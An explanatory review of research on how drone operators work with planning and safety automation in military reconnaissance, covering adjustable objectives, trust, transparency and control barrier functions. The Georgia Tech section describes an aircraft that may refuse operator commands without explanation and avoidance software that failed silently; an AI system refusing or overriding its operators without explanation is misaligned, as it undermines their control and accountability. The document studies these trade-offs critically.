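A planner can change its route during a mission without new weights if its estimates change. In *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (2026), simulated drones scout for a ground vehicle that weighs travel time against exposure to threats, and the vehicle replans its route as the drones discover threat zones. When the priorities themselves change, somebody has to alter the *objective function*, the formula the software uses to score plans.

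Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested what happens when the operator can do this during a mission. Thirty students and researchers, only one of whom had military experience, each supervised four simulated vehicles, including an armed aircraft. Software proposed schedules, which the operators accepted, rejected or modified. The objective function could include five quantities: area covered, search tasks the operator had created, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed, and fuel efficiency.

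One group of ten worked with a fixed objective, another could prioritize one quantity at a time, and the last could prioritize any combination. A selected quantity had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of zero when unselected so that the software wouldn't plan attacks without permission. The researchers allowed only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value, an effect called anchoring.

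Each participant flew two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement, which set the priorities and prohibitions, stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, for instance from covering as much area as possible to tracking known targets closely.

| | Fixed objective | One priority at a time | Any combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall mission performance | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
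| Average changes to the objective per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Operators who destroyed a target while this was forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-rated performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

The operators who could combine priorities also answered questions about the mission more accurately than those limited to one priority. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign of better situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Their advantage over the fixed-objective group on the same questions just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Both groups with an adjustable objective were clearly better than the fixed group at correcting target labels when new intelligence arrived.

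Being limited to one priority had an advantage when the orders had only one. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching came first, the operators with this limit found the most targets. But they also had to switch back and forth to get acceptable plans, and Clare and colleagues think the extra work probably led to the three violations. The evidence for that is suggestive at best. If three of the thirty operators would have broken the rule anyway, all three would have been in the same group by chance about 9% of the time.

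With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on performance. Clare and colleagues also leave open whether the operators achieved anything that a better fixed objective couldn't have. Some operators still didn't trust the software, and one who could combine priorities wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The larger limitation for reconnaissance near threats is that none of the five quantities measured danger to the vehicles or the chance of discovery. The study shows that people can manage changing priorities without being overloaded, but not how well they would weigh getting an image against the risk of losing an aircraft.

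An earlier study by Forest and colleagues, summarised by Clare and colleagues, did include risk among the adjustable weights. Its six participants planned missions in advance and were told to maximise the value of targets and minimise time. The interface that didn't let them change the weights produced the best plans by those two measures. The participants later said they had applied their own tolerance for risk. If the instructions should have included risk, the plans made with adjustable weights may not have been worse overall. The 2020 survey describes a similar mismatch, in which the operator wants to avoid alerting the enemy while the software saves fuel.

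People can help a planner considerably by guiding it with goals. In a related search-and-track experiment, Cummings, How and colleagues found that human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%.

Later work has mostly improved the software and has not yet tested operators in the same way. *The Operable Pareto Front* proposes a scheduler that accepts a new balance between delay and energy at any time, because speed may matter most while rescuers look for survivors and endurance may matter more afterwards. *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026) changes a search objective in flight on a preset schedule, without an operator. It reports that this is worthwhile for small fleets and that the benefit shrinks as aircraft are added.

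The closest successors with military users come from the German Aerospace Center, where researchers are designing a display for a fighter pilot who manages several drones. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, describe software that monitors measures such as risk and proposes new plans when one of them leaves its preset bounds. In a workshop, German Air Force pilots said they would want to adjust these plans at a high level, for example by changing the risk level or by putting the tasks ahead of the timing, within the commander's intent (the mission's purpose, desired end state and limits). They also found the risk information too detailed. The researchers plan a formal evaluation in a flight simulator, since the pilots' opinions of a mock-up don't show whether the display improves decisions.

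Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, show how the same display would present alternative plans side by side, such as one with a high chance of success but poor survival for the drones and one with the reverse. But each plan also has a single "mission success rate" at the top, which combines compliance with the objectives and the level of risk. In their example, 60% compliance and 80% risk give a success rate of 40%. They don't state the weights, but the figure would fit a simple average of 60% compliance and 20% safety (100% minus the risk). If so, a plan with 20% compliance and 40% risk would also show 40%, and a pilot in a hurry who looked only at the success rate would see no difference between the two plans.

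## How operators judge risk and use automated advice

When planning software recommends a route, the operator has to decide whether to take it, usually in less time than redoing the calculation would take. The recommendation may be wrong because the software missed a launcher, or because it weighs the goals differently from the commander.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

Researchers call it *misuse* when an operator accepts incorrect advice, and *disuse* when an operator rejects correct advice. An example of misuse is flying the middle route on the planner's recommendation when the planner has no data on a radar beside that route. Disuse would be taking the far route because last week's recommendation went badly, even though the recommended middle route is sound. The aircraft then returns with a poorer picture, and nobody may realise that a better one was available.

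It is tempting to measure both problems by asking operators how much they trust the system, or by counting how often they agree with it. Suppose a system chooses between two routes 100 times and is right 80 times. Three imaginary operators might respond like this:

| Operator | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice accepted (of 20) | Disuse | Misuse | Correct decisions (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
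| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Accepts 80% of advice at random | 64 | 16 | 20% | 80% | 68 |
| Checks the advice | 72 | 8 | 10% | 40% | 84 |

The last two operators each accept 80 recommendations and might report the same level of trust, but one makes twice as many mistakes as the other. Accepting every recommendation also leads to fewer mistakes than checking them badly, so more scepticism doesn't always help.

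Whether people rely on advice also depends on factors other than trust. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, mention the risk attached to the decision and the operator's own skill at the task. For example, an operator who trusts the planner may still check its route because the aircraft is hard to replace, while one who distrusts it may accept the route because there is no time to work out another.

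### The Michigan experiments

Researchers at the University of Michigan and their colleagues tested whether people respond better to a system that weighs risk the way they do. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments in which a total of 54 students played a reconnaissance game about a soldier and a drone searching a town for gunmen.

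Each mission had 40 sites and a limit of 25 minutes. At each site, the drone reported the chance that a gunman was inside, and a recommender program advised the participant either to go straight in or to wait about 15 seconds for an armoured robot. The soldier lost 5 points of health when meeting a gunman without the robot. Waiting did not reduce health, but waiting at every site would have used ten of the 25 minutes. There were gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites. The participant made the final choice each time, then moved a slider to show how much they trusted the recommender.

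Everyone played three missions, each with a different version of the recommender:

- The *fixed* version used its own weights for health and time, and treated the participant's weights as identical.
- The *learning* version estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict what the participant would do, but still based its advice on its own weights.
- The *adaptive* version estimated the participant's weights and based its advice on them.

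To estimate the weights, the software has to work backwards from a person's choices. It represents the person's goals as a weighted sum with a single unknown, the weight *w* on health:

cost = w × health lost + (1 − w) × time lost

The simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) used the same penalty, 10 units before weighting, for meeting a gunman unprotected and for waiting for the robot. With these values, a person with a health weight of 0.7 should wait when the chance of a gunman is above 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). The threshold falls to 11% at a weight of 0.9, and at 0.5 waiting is never the better choice.

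The software can't simply read the weight off each choice, because a person may go straight in out of trust in the advice. It therefore uses a model of behaviour in which a person with trust *t* follows the advice with probability *t* and otherwise decides alone. If *q* is the chance that the person would have picked the recommended action alone, then:

chance of accepting = t + (1 − t) × q

chance of rejecting = (1 − t) × (1 − q)

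In the model, *q* is higher when the recommended action has the lower expected loss for that person, but the person can still make mistakes. After each choice, the software uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights that would have made that choice likely.

The software's estimate of a person's weight changes much more when they reject its recommendation than when they follow it. Suppose weights of 0.3 and 0.8 start out equally likely, trust is 0.5, the drone reports a 60% chance of a gunman, and the software recommends going straight in. If the person waits for the robot instead, the probability that their weight is 0.8 rises from 50% to over 99%, using the simulation's values. If the person goes in, it falls to about 35%, or to about 48% if trust is 0.9.

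### What adapting achieved

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the software started from an estimate based on earlier players from the same university, who had leaned towards saving health. In the second, with 24 other students, it started with every weight equally likely. These are the averages for the fixed and adaptive versions:

| | Experiment 1, fixed | Experiment 1, adaptive | Experiment 2, fixed | Experiment 2, adaptive |
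| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations accepted (of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the system (7-point scale) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Performance score | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

In the second experiment, the version that adapted its advice produced significantly higher trust, more agreement and lower workload. The learning version, with an average trust of 0.45, did hardly better than the fixed one, so estimating people's weights helped only when the estimates were used to change the advice.

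In the first experiment, adapting the recommender made no significant difference to trust, agreement or performance, and lowered participants' intention to rely on it. Bhat and Shi suggest that the recommender already suited most of them, and that its small adjustments may have made it harder to predict.

Whether the recommender shared participants' priorities made no significant difference to their performance in either experiment. The performance score combined the soldier's remaining health with the remaining time, using the weights each participant had stated before the mission. Bhat and colleagues think the drone's reports usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves. In the second experiment, participants rejected about 12 of the fixed version's 40 recommendations, apparently with little loss in performance.

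A sensible starting estimate may matter more than adapting to each person. Students trusted the fixed version in the first experiment more than the adaptive version in the second, although the two experiments used different groups of students. Military operators who share the same training might also need little individual adjustment. The 2024 chapter isn't an independent test of this, because its 24 participants are the ones from the second experiment.

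The chapter's simulations suggest that a mismatch matters more when the threat is higher. Simulated people kept most of their trust in a recommender with different weights when each site had a 30% chance of a gunman, but lost much more of it when the chance was 70%. Trust was also low when the person and the recommender were both extremely cautious, particularly at lower levels of threat. In the model, trust depends on what happened at the site. If a cautious person waits at a site with a 30% chance of a gunman, seven times out of ten there is no gunman and the advice looks like a waste of time, so trust can fall even when the advice is right by the person's own standards.

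None of these results separates misuse from disuse. A participant who accepted 36 recommendations may have accepted several bad ones, and the count of agreements would not show this.

Applying the results to the loss of a vehicle is also an inference, because the participants risked a soldier's health. They might have gone straight in more often if only a drone could be damaged. The method of inferring weights could still work, since it needs only repeated choices between two kinds of loss. But a crew watching the headland may make only three or four risky choices in a night, rather than 40, and secrecy would add another weight to estimate.

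### Why not just ask operators about risk?

A questionnaire would be quicker than watching an operator make dozens of choices, but people may describe their attitude to risk inaccurately. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 82 people imagined buying groceries during the COVID-19 pandemic and chose between paths through the shop that took 5, 10 or 20 minutes, with more sick customers on the shorter paths. Their choices did not correlate with how adventurous they said they were.

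Most participants' choices also departed from a simple comparison of expected risks. Suresh and colleagues report that cumulative prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities, described the choices better than two simpler models. Their method partly guaranteed this result. They measured the theory's error as the smallest of three deviations, including those used for the simpler models, so its error could never be larger than theirs.

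Distorted probabilities would still be a problem for software that infers weights. Under one setting of the Prelec formula from the previous section, a person treats a 1% risk as if it were 12%. The Michigan method has no term for this distortion, so it would overestimate how much the person cares about the loss by a factor of 12. The same setting turns a 20% risk into only 28%, so a weight inferred on a safe route would greatly exaggerate the person's caution on a dangerous one.

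### Showing the operator the reasons

Transparency is how much a system shows the operator of its plan, reasons and uncertainty. In principle, it should reduce both misuse and disuse, because an operator who can see how the software reached its advice is more likely to find any mistake in it.

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia, working with Australian defence researchers, have tested this in a series of experiments. Participants choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and discoverability, meaning how easily third parties could find it. Each score has a weight set by the mission, and hazards such as storms change the scores of vehicles whose routes they affect. A recommender proposes one vehicle, but sometimes overlooks a hazard or miscalculates its effect.

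With low transparency, the display shows little more than the weights. With high transparency, it also shows which vehicle the software rated better on each score, which hazards it counted and how much each one changed the result. If a storm is on the map but not in the software's bar chart, the participant can see that the software missed it.

More transparency has reduced disuse (rejecting good advice) more reliably than misuse (accepting bad advice). *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 73 students used a recommender that was right 80% of the time. They rejected 12% of the good recommendations with low transparency and 8% with high transparency. Misuse didn't change significantly, and participants became more inclined to accept recommendations whether or not they were correct. The second experiment, with 88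 students, also found less disuse, no significant change in misuse, and faster correct decisions.

The recommender's reliability helps to explain the difference. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a recommender that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. People tended to reject too much good advice from the less reliable recommender, but the fuller display eliminated the excess. They also tended to accept bad advice from the more reliable one, even with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues think people check a system less when it is usually right, and so may not study the explanation closely enough to spot an error.

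The study measured accuracy strictly. Participants were scored as correctly accepting advice only if they also judged correctly whether the software's information was accurate, so some who chose the right vehicle were marked wrong. The finding about misuse is still worrying for reconnaissance, because operators are most likely to miss the first serious mistake of a planner that has avoided radars correctly for months, and a better explanation on the screen may not help.

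Labels showing the software's confidence had no overall benefit either. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students used a recommender that was right 75% of the time, and some also saw its advice labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label was "somewhat", these students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. Showing the recommender's reasoning did improve students' decisions.

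Operators could also choose when to see the reasoning, on the theory that they would pay more attention to an explanation they had asked for. The two 2025 experiments tested this, and participants opened the fuller display on 39% and 43% of missions. In the first experiment, they opened it more often on missions they had rated as difficult. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 participants never opened it. Giving people the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate than showing everyone the fuller display.

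Discoverability was one of the scores in these tasks, but the mission set the weight of each score, so participants never had to decide how much secrecy mattered. The experiments show how well people check a calculation under time pressure, but provide little evidence about whether a person would accept a higher chance of losing the aircraft to get a better picture.

### Where the findings conflict

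A broader review found more favourable results for transparency. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) examined 17 experiments, about half of them military. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task and the type of system, and the review included only peer-reviewed work published up to January 2021.

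The later Australian work is broadly consistent with this, but better performance and higher trust ratings can conceal a problem with misuse. In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their group's experiments. On average, high transparency reduced disuse, improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, sped up correct decisions and raised trust. But it didn't reduce misuse, and it made people more inclined to agree with the software.

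Even the combined result may be too favourable. The analysis apparently leaves out two studies from 2021, because all four earlier experiments it includes found that transparency helped people tell good advice from bad. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), more transparency didn't make decisions more accurate. In the other study, by Adella Bhaskara and others, it made people worse at telling good advice from bad and less likely to reject bad advice.

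The group's findings also conflict on whether people take more care when more is at stake. Loft and colleagues paid participants a bonus and deducted more of it for mistakes on high-risk missions. Participants could check the software's advice with a calculator, but had to pay to use it. On high-risk missions, they checked more often, rejected more of the bad advice and reported a higher workload. They checked less often when the software was more transparent.

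The first of the 2025 experiments used the same kind of bonus but found no effect of risk on accuracy. Participants opened the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, but the difference wasn't significant. The results may differ from the earlier ones because the earlier participants had a calculator to check the answer, while the later ones could only look at more of the software's reasoning. The students may also not have cared much about a bonus of at most 30 Australian dollars, though Tatasciore and colleagues doubt this because a similar bonus had worked before. It remains uncertain whether operators would check a route more carefully because a $30 million aircraft was flying it.

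### Blame when the outcome comes late

Participants in the Michigan and Australian experiments learned the outcome of each choice almost immediately, but a reconnaissance crew often has to wait. Analysts may need days to decide what the pictures show, and a silent underwater vehicle returns with its recordings weeks after the choice that produced them. If an adversary sees the aircraft and moves its launchers in response, the crew may never find out.

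Small risks also make it hard to learn from outcomes. Suppose a planner rates a route at a 2% chance of loss when the true figure is 4%. An operator who flies the route 20 times has a 44% chance of having no losses (0.96²⁰), which would give them little reason to doubt the planner.

After a bad result, the operator has to work out which piece of advice caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this at the Georgia Institute of Technology with 26 video game players. Each player commanded five aircraft in a naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many to use to defend the player's own carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. In each of six games, players made one decision a minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end.

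The timing of the defence affected the score most, and players tended to do better when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. Yet after a bad game, players often kept the same defence and switched from attacking early to attacking late. After a good game, they were more likely to keep the timing of their attack. Heavy defeats also pushed players towards more cautious strategies overall, but narrow ones had no reliable effect.

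Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser, but they infer the blame from changes in play. A player who attacks later keeps more aircraft in reserve, so the change may have been a clumsy attempt to fix the defence. Parakh and Feigh suggest something similar. Some games were also deliberately harder than others, so a bad score didn't necessarily mean that anyone had chosen badly. It is safer to conclude that players changed something that mattered little and often left the more important problem alone.

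A reconnaissance crew could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one program plans the aircraft's route, another warns of radars and a third picks out possible launchers in the images. The aircraft is shot down because the warning program missed a radar, but the crew mainly remembers accepting the planned route. They may start rejecting good routes (disuse) while still relying on the faulty warnings (misuse). A log of what each program recommended, and what it had detected at the time, would help the crew find the cause.

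### Should software copy the operator's attitude to risk?

The best evidence for copying the operator's weights is the second Michigan experiment, in which people accepted about seven more recommendations per mission and reported less frustration when the software did so. An operator who must repeatedly overrule a planner near a threat loses time and may stop reading its advice. Adapting to operators could also capture knowledge that the software lacks. If experienced operators keep avoiding a valley that the planner rates as safe, they may know something about it, although the software would wrongly record their choice as general caution.

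The objection is that software can easily get operators to agree with it by recommending what they would have chosen anyway. In the previous section's example, the middle route was best when the commander set the penalty for losing the aircraft at 20 points. If an operator worried about being blamed for a crash behaved as if the penalty were 80, software that copied this attitude would recommend the far route, cutting the chance of identifying the launchers from 70% to 40%. For an operator who behaved as if the penalty were only 3, it would recommend the close route, with a 20% chance of losing the aircraft. Both operators would agree with their software, but neither would be doing what the commander wanted.

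Copying the operator's weights also removes a useful warning. When the planner keeps the commander's weights, a disagreement is a sign that either the planner or the operator may have made a mistake. That sign disappears if the planner copies the operator, even when the operator is wrong. An operator who became more cautious after a recent loss, as players did after heavy defeats in the naval game, would soon have a more cautious planner as well. Parakh and Feigh cite earlier work which found that personalised systems can strengthen people's existing biases in this way.

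Bhat and colleagues share some of these doubts. They point out that a person's values may not be the best ones for the task, and that fully matching the values of an extremely cautious person could reduce both performance and trust. They suggest looking for a middle ground between copying people's values and ignoring them.

For reconnaissance, one compromise would be to keep the commander's weights in the planner and show the operator where their own choices imply different ones. The display might show that the operator's recent choices treat losing the aircraft as four times as bad as the commander does. The operator could then reconsider, or tell the commander that the weights look wrong. The learning version in the Michigan experiments was similar in that it estimated people's weights without adopting them, and it gained almost no extra trust. But it used the estimate only for its own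 predictions, so the experiment didn't test whether people would respond to seeing the difference.

The software could still adapt to the operator where the commander has no preference, such as between two routes that score almost the same and are both within the risk limit. Commanders can also narrow the gap by explaining their weights before the mission. In the first Michigan experiment, people accepted 36 of 40 recommendations from software that never adapted to them, apparently because its weights were already close to their own.

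## Who steers when a vehicle nears a threat

An operator can ignore a recommended route. Near a launcher, designers may want the software to do more than recommend, because a Reaper covers about six kilometres a minute and could enter an engagement zone while its operator is still reading an alert. Designers have to decide who chooses the course and who is responsible for keeping the aircraft out of the zone, and they can give one job to the operator and the other to the software.

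*Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes four divisions of authority that they built into a flight simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In all four, the aircraft flies a search pattern by itself until the operator clicks a point on the map.

| Division | Who chooses the course | Who must avoid engagement zones | What follows a click on the map |
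| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person steers and avoids threats | Operator | Operator | The aircraft flies to the point |
| The machine may refuse | Operator and machine | Operator | The aircraft flies to the point, or refuses and continues its pattern |
| The machine bends the path | Operator | Operator and machine | The aircraft heads for the point but goes around any zone |
| The machine only suggests | Operator | Operator | The aircraft flies to the point; on request, the machine proposes a better search pattern |

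If the aircraft can reject commands, the operator has to keep it out of danger without being sure that it will carry out a command to turn away. This makes it hard to justify holding anyone responsible for the result.

A machine that only suggests a detour is managed by consent, meaning the operator must approve the detour before the vehicle takes it. A machine that changes the path itself has more power than it would under management by exception, because the operator can change the destination but can't veto the detour.

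### How software bends a path

The usual tool for bending a path is a *control barrier function*, a formula for the vehicle's safety margin that software uses to limit its commands. For a circular zone, the Georgia Tech group used:

h = (distance from the launcher)² − (radius of the zone)²

The margin h is positive outside the zone, zero on its edge and negative inside. The software then limits how fast the margin may shrink:

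rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that equals zero when h is zero. A simple choice is a constant k times h, which lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large and not at all when it is zero. A vehicle that starts outside the zone and always satisfies this condition can't enter it.

Many commands will usually satisfy the condition. The software picks the one closest to what the operator or autopilot requested, by solving:

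minimise |permitted command − requested command|²

If the requested command is already permitted, the software passes it on unchanged. It repeats the calculation continually, with one condition for each zone.

Suppose a launcher's zone has a radius of 40 kilometres, the aircraft flies at 6 kilometres a minute, and k is 0.5 per minute. At 50 kilometres from the launcher, h is 2,500 − 1,600 = 900, so it may shrink by at most 0.5 × 900 = 450 a minute. Flying straight at the launcher would shrink it by 2 × 50 × 6 = 600 a minute, so the aircraft must turn enough to close the distance by no more than 4.5 kilometres a minute.

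| Distance from launcher | Margin h (km²) | Fastest permitted approach (km per minute) | Smallest turn away from the launcher at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km | 2,000 | 8.3 | None |
| 50 km | 900 | 4.5 | 41° |
| 45 km | 425 | 2.4 | 67° |
| 41 km | 81 | 0.5 | 85° |
| 40 km | 0 | 0 | 90° |

An aircraft heading straight in would start to turn at about 54 kilometres and would be flying along the edge of the zone by the time it got there. With k at 0.1, the software would start to interfere at 132 kilometres. With k at 2, it would not interfere until 43 kilometres, which leaves little room for an aircraft that turns slowly.

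The closest permitted command isn't always sensible. If the software can change the aircraft's speed, it replaces "straight in at 6 kilometres a minute" with "straight in at 4.5", which slows the aircraft but doesn't steer it around the zone. The Georgia Tech group paired the barrier with A*, a standard route-finding method that can plan a route around the zone.

### When the zone is in the wrong place, or the view is inside it

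The calculation keeps the aircraft outside a circle around the launcher's position on the map. If the real launcher is 10 kilometres closer than the map shows, an aircraft that the software places 41 kilometres away may be only 31 away. The software then calculates a margin of 81 when the true figure is −639, and the display looks normal. If the launcher has moved the other way, the software keeps the aircraft out of safe airspace.

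A worst-case zone would cover this error, but adding 10 kilometres to the radius increases the forbidden area by 56%.

The method also cannot account for what lies inside the circle. The imaginary camera from earlier examples can recognise the launchers only from within 25 kilometres, which is well inside this zone. If the operator clicks on a launcher, the aircraft will fly to the edge of the zone and get no closer. It may stay there for some time, within sight of the adversary, without ever getting a usable image. Changing k won't help, because k affects how abruptly the aircraft turns, not where the edge is. Only a smaller radius would let the camera get closer, and that means accepting more risk.

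Several zones together can leave the software with no permitted command. For example, if two armed ships approach from opposite sides, moving away from one may mean moving towards the other. The guarantee holds only while the calculation has a solution.

### The F-16 flight tests

The basic formula can also require a turn that the aircraft cannot physically make. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on a modified F-16 fighter. Its software, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's present position as a backup manoeuvre. It sets its margin to the smallest one the aircraft would have during that turn, so it can tell whether a safe way out still exists.

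Guardrails doesn't look for the closest permitted command. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup turn:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup takes effect. If β is 1, the backup makes up about 5% of the command at a margin of 3, half of it at 0.7, and all of it at zero. The pilot therefore loses control gradually and gets it back when turning away from the limit.

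The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 with the test pilot school at Edwards Air Force Base. The software enforced an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, an acceleration range of 0.2 to 4 g, and a geofence (a boundary the aircraft must not cross). A pilot on board tried to break these limits, in one case repeatedly over ten minutes. Singletary and colleagues report that every scenario succeeded and believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

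The aircraft exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g because its controls responded differently from the simplified model in the software. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. A stronger blend would have reduced the bobbing, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control. One scenario, which combined a geofence with an altitude floor, ended when the pilot took over. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so an independent test would be useful.

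These flights are good evidence that software can hold a fast aircraft within known limits while a pilot actively works against it, but they provide little evidence about flying near launchers. The geofence was a fixed straight line in a known place with open sky on the other side, whereas engagement zones can move, overlap or be mapped in the wrong place. The pilot sat in the cockpit and could feel the aircraft resist, which a remote operator with a delayed satellite picture could not. The pilot also had nothing to gain by crossing the line.

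### The Georgia Tech experiment

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, tested how people work with such a system on a reconnaissance mission. They told participants that the military had lost satellite control of its drones and was putting newly recruited intelligence analysts aboard autonomous aircraft. Each participant sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and searched for armed ships hidden among fishing and cargo vessels off the coast of San Diego.

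Participants identified each ship by pointing at it on the screen. They then had to get the aircraft close enough for a long-range camera to show the ship's type, and closer still for a sharper camera to show whether it was a threat. Entering an armed ship's engagement zone damaged the aircraft.

Thirty people finished the study, and Agbeyibor and colleagues analysed complete data from 27, of whom 22 had never flown an aircraft. Each flew eight missions, using all four divisions of authority at two levels of workload. The easier missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots. The harder ones had 20 ships moving at 15 knots and a more complicated search pattern.

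In a companion paper, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, compared missions in which participants did all the avoiding with missions in which the software bent the path. They scored each mission like this:

score = [2 − (damage ÷ greatest damage + time ÷ longest time)] ÷ 2

The score weights damage and time equally, measuring each against the worst result among all participants, and a higher score is better. A mission with half the greatest damage and 60% of the longest time would score 0.45. Because the scale depends on the worst results, one flight with extreme damage would make damage count for less in everyone else's score.

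| | Person avoids, low workload | Software avoids, low workload | Person avoids, high workload | Software avoids, high workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interquartile range of scores | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.057 |
| Passed the situation-awareness question | No clear difference | No clear difference | 70.3% | 44.4% |

With few ships, participants took almost no damage with or without the avoidance software. With many ships, damage rose when participants had to avoid threats themselves. The software prevented most of that damage but made missions longer. In a later paper from the same group, Jimenez Cortes, Coogan and colleagues found that missions took up to 20% longer because the barriers slowed the aircraft and lengthened its path.

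The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores, fell from 0.163 to 0.057 when the software avoided threats, so most participants did about equally well. Agbeyibor and colleagues see this as an advantage for a military that has to rely on new recruits, since even the least skilled operator would reach a fairly predictable standard.

That conclusion needs a large qualification, because on some of the harder missions the software found no permitted command and the aircraft flew on into engagement zones without warning anyone. The plot of damage scores for these missions shows five outliers from such failures and leaves out five scores that were more than two standard deviations from the average. An interquartile range ignores the best and worst quarters of the results, so these flights barely affect it. But they matter most to someone trying to preserve a fleet,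 because the aircraft might not come back.

### What happened to situation awareness

A person can rescue the aircraft from such a failure only if they notice it, and participants seem to have been less aware of their surroundings when the software avoided threats for them. On the harder missions, 19 of the 27 participants passed the situation-awareness question when they avoided threats themselves, compared with 12 when the software did.

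However, each mission had only one question, and the examples in the companion paper differ between the two arrangements. After a hard mission in which participants avoided threats themselves, the example question is how many red (armed) ships had appeared. After a hard mission with automatic avoidance, it is which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may be harder, although a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest that participants relied too heavily on the software or had too much to do. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of changing the question.

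Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station just as much when the software steered vehicles away from threats, so any drop in their awareness wasn't because they looked away. They may have been concentrating on classifying ships, which the automation was meant to let them do.

On the harder missions, participants' awareness was highest when the software only suggested search patterns and they had to review each one. This fits the idea that making decisions keeps people informed. But the software didn't propose detours around threats, and participants complained that its search patterns ran through engagement zones. The experiment therefore didn't test the most obvious alternative to automatic avoidance, in which the software proposes a detour and waits for approval.

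### What participants preferred

Participants liked automatic avoidance best. They said it left them in full control of where the aircraft was going, helped them stay out of danger, and let them think further ahead. Yet most said that in real life they would hesitate to trust the software with precise navigation close to enemy ships, the job it was built for. Those who experienced a failure trusted it less afterwards, which Agbeyibor and colleagues reasonably regard as a sensible correction.

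Participants found the arrangement in which the machine could refuse most frustrating, and they blamed the lack of explanation. But they also rated their own performance highest in that arrangement, so their frustration doesn't show that refusals made them fly worse. A message such as "refused: armed ship ahead" might have removed much of the frustration, but the experiment didn't test refusals with explanations.

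Several features of the experiment limit what it can say about unmanned reconnaissance:

- The participants were playing a crew aboard the aircraft. Damage would have endangered them, and they had no communication delay.
- The screen showed every armed ship's zone once they had identified it, and the zones were exactly where the screen put them.
- A clearer picture earned no points, so nobody had a reason to accept damage for one.
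- Nobody was trying to stay hidden.

An aircraft that steers around a wood that looks empty may reveal that its owner knows about the launcher inside. If an informant's tip prompted the flight, automatic avoidance could protect the aircraft but expose the informant.

In *Human-AI Collaboration Aboard Crewed Autonomous Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Aircraft*, Agbeyibor (2024) proposed reducing the delay by adapting the software to the operator's attention. The abstract of the finished thesis, which Agbeyibor was due to defend in November 2025, reports without figures that adjusting the safety margin in this way improved safety while keeping missions efficient. The approach depends on how well the software can measure attention, and the earlier eye-tracking results suggest this may be difficult, because a person can look steadily at the right screen and still miss what matters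 on it.

### Should the operator be able to override avoidance?

Suppose the operator watching the headland could recognise the launchers by flying 15 kilometres into the zone, but the software won't allow it. The operator might object that the map is wrong or that the picture is worth the danger.

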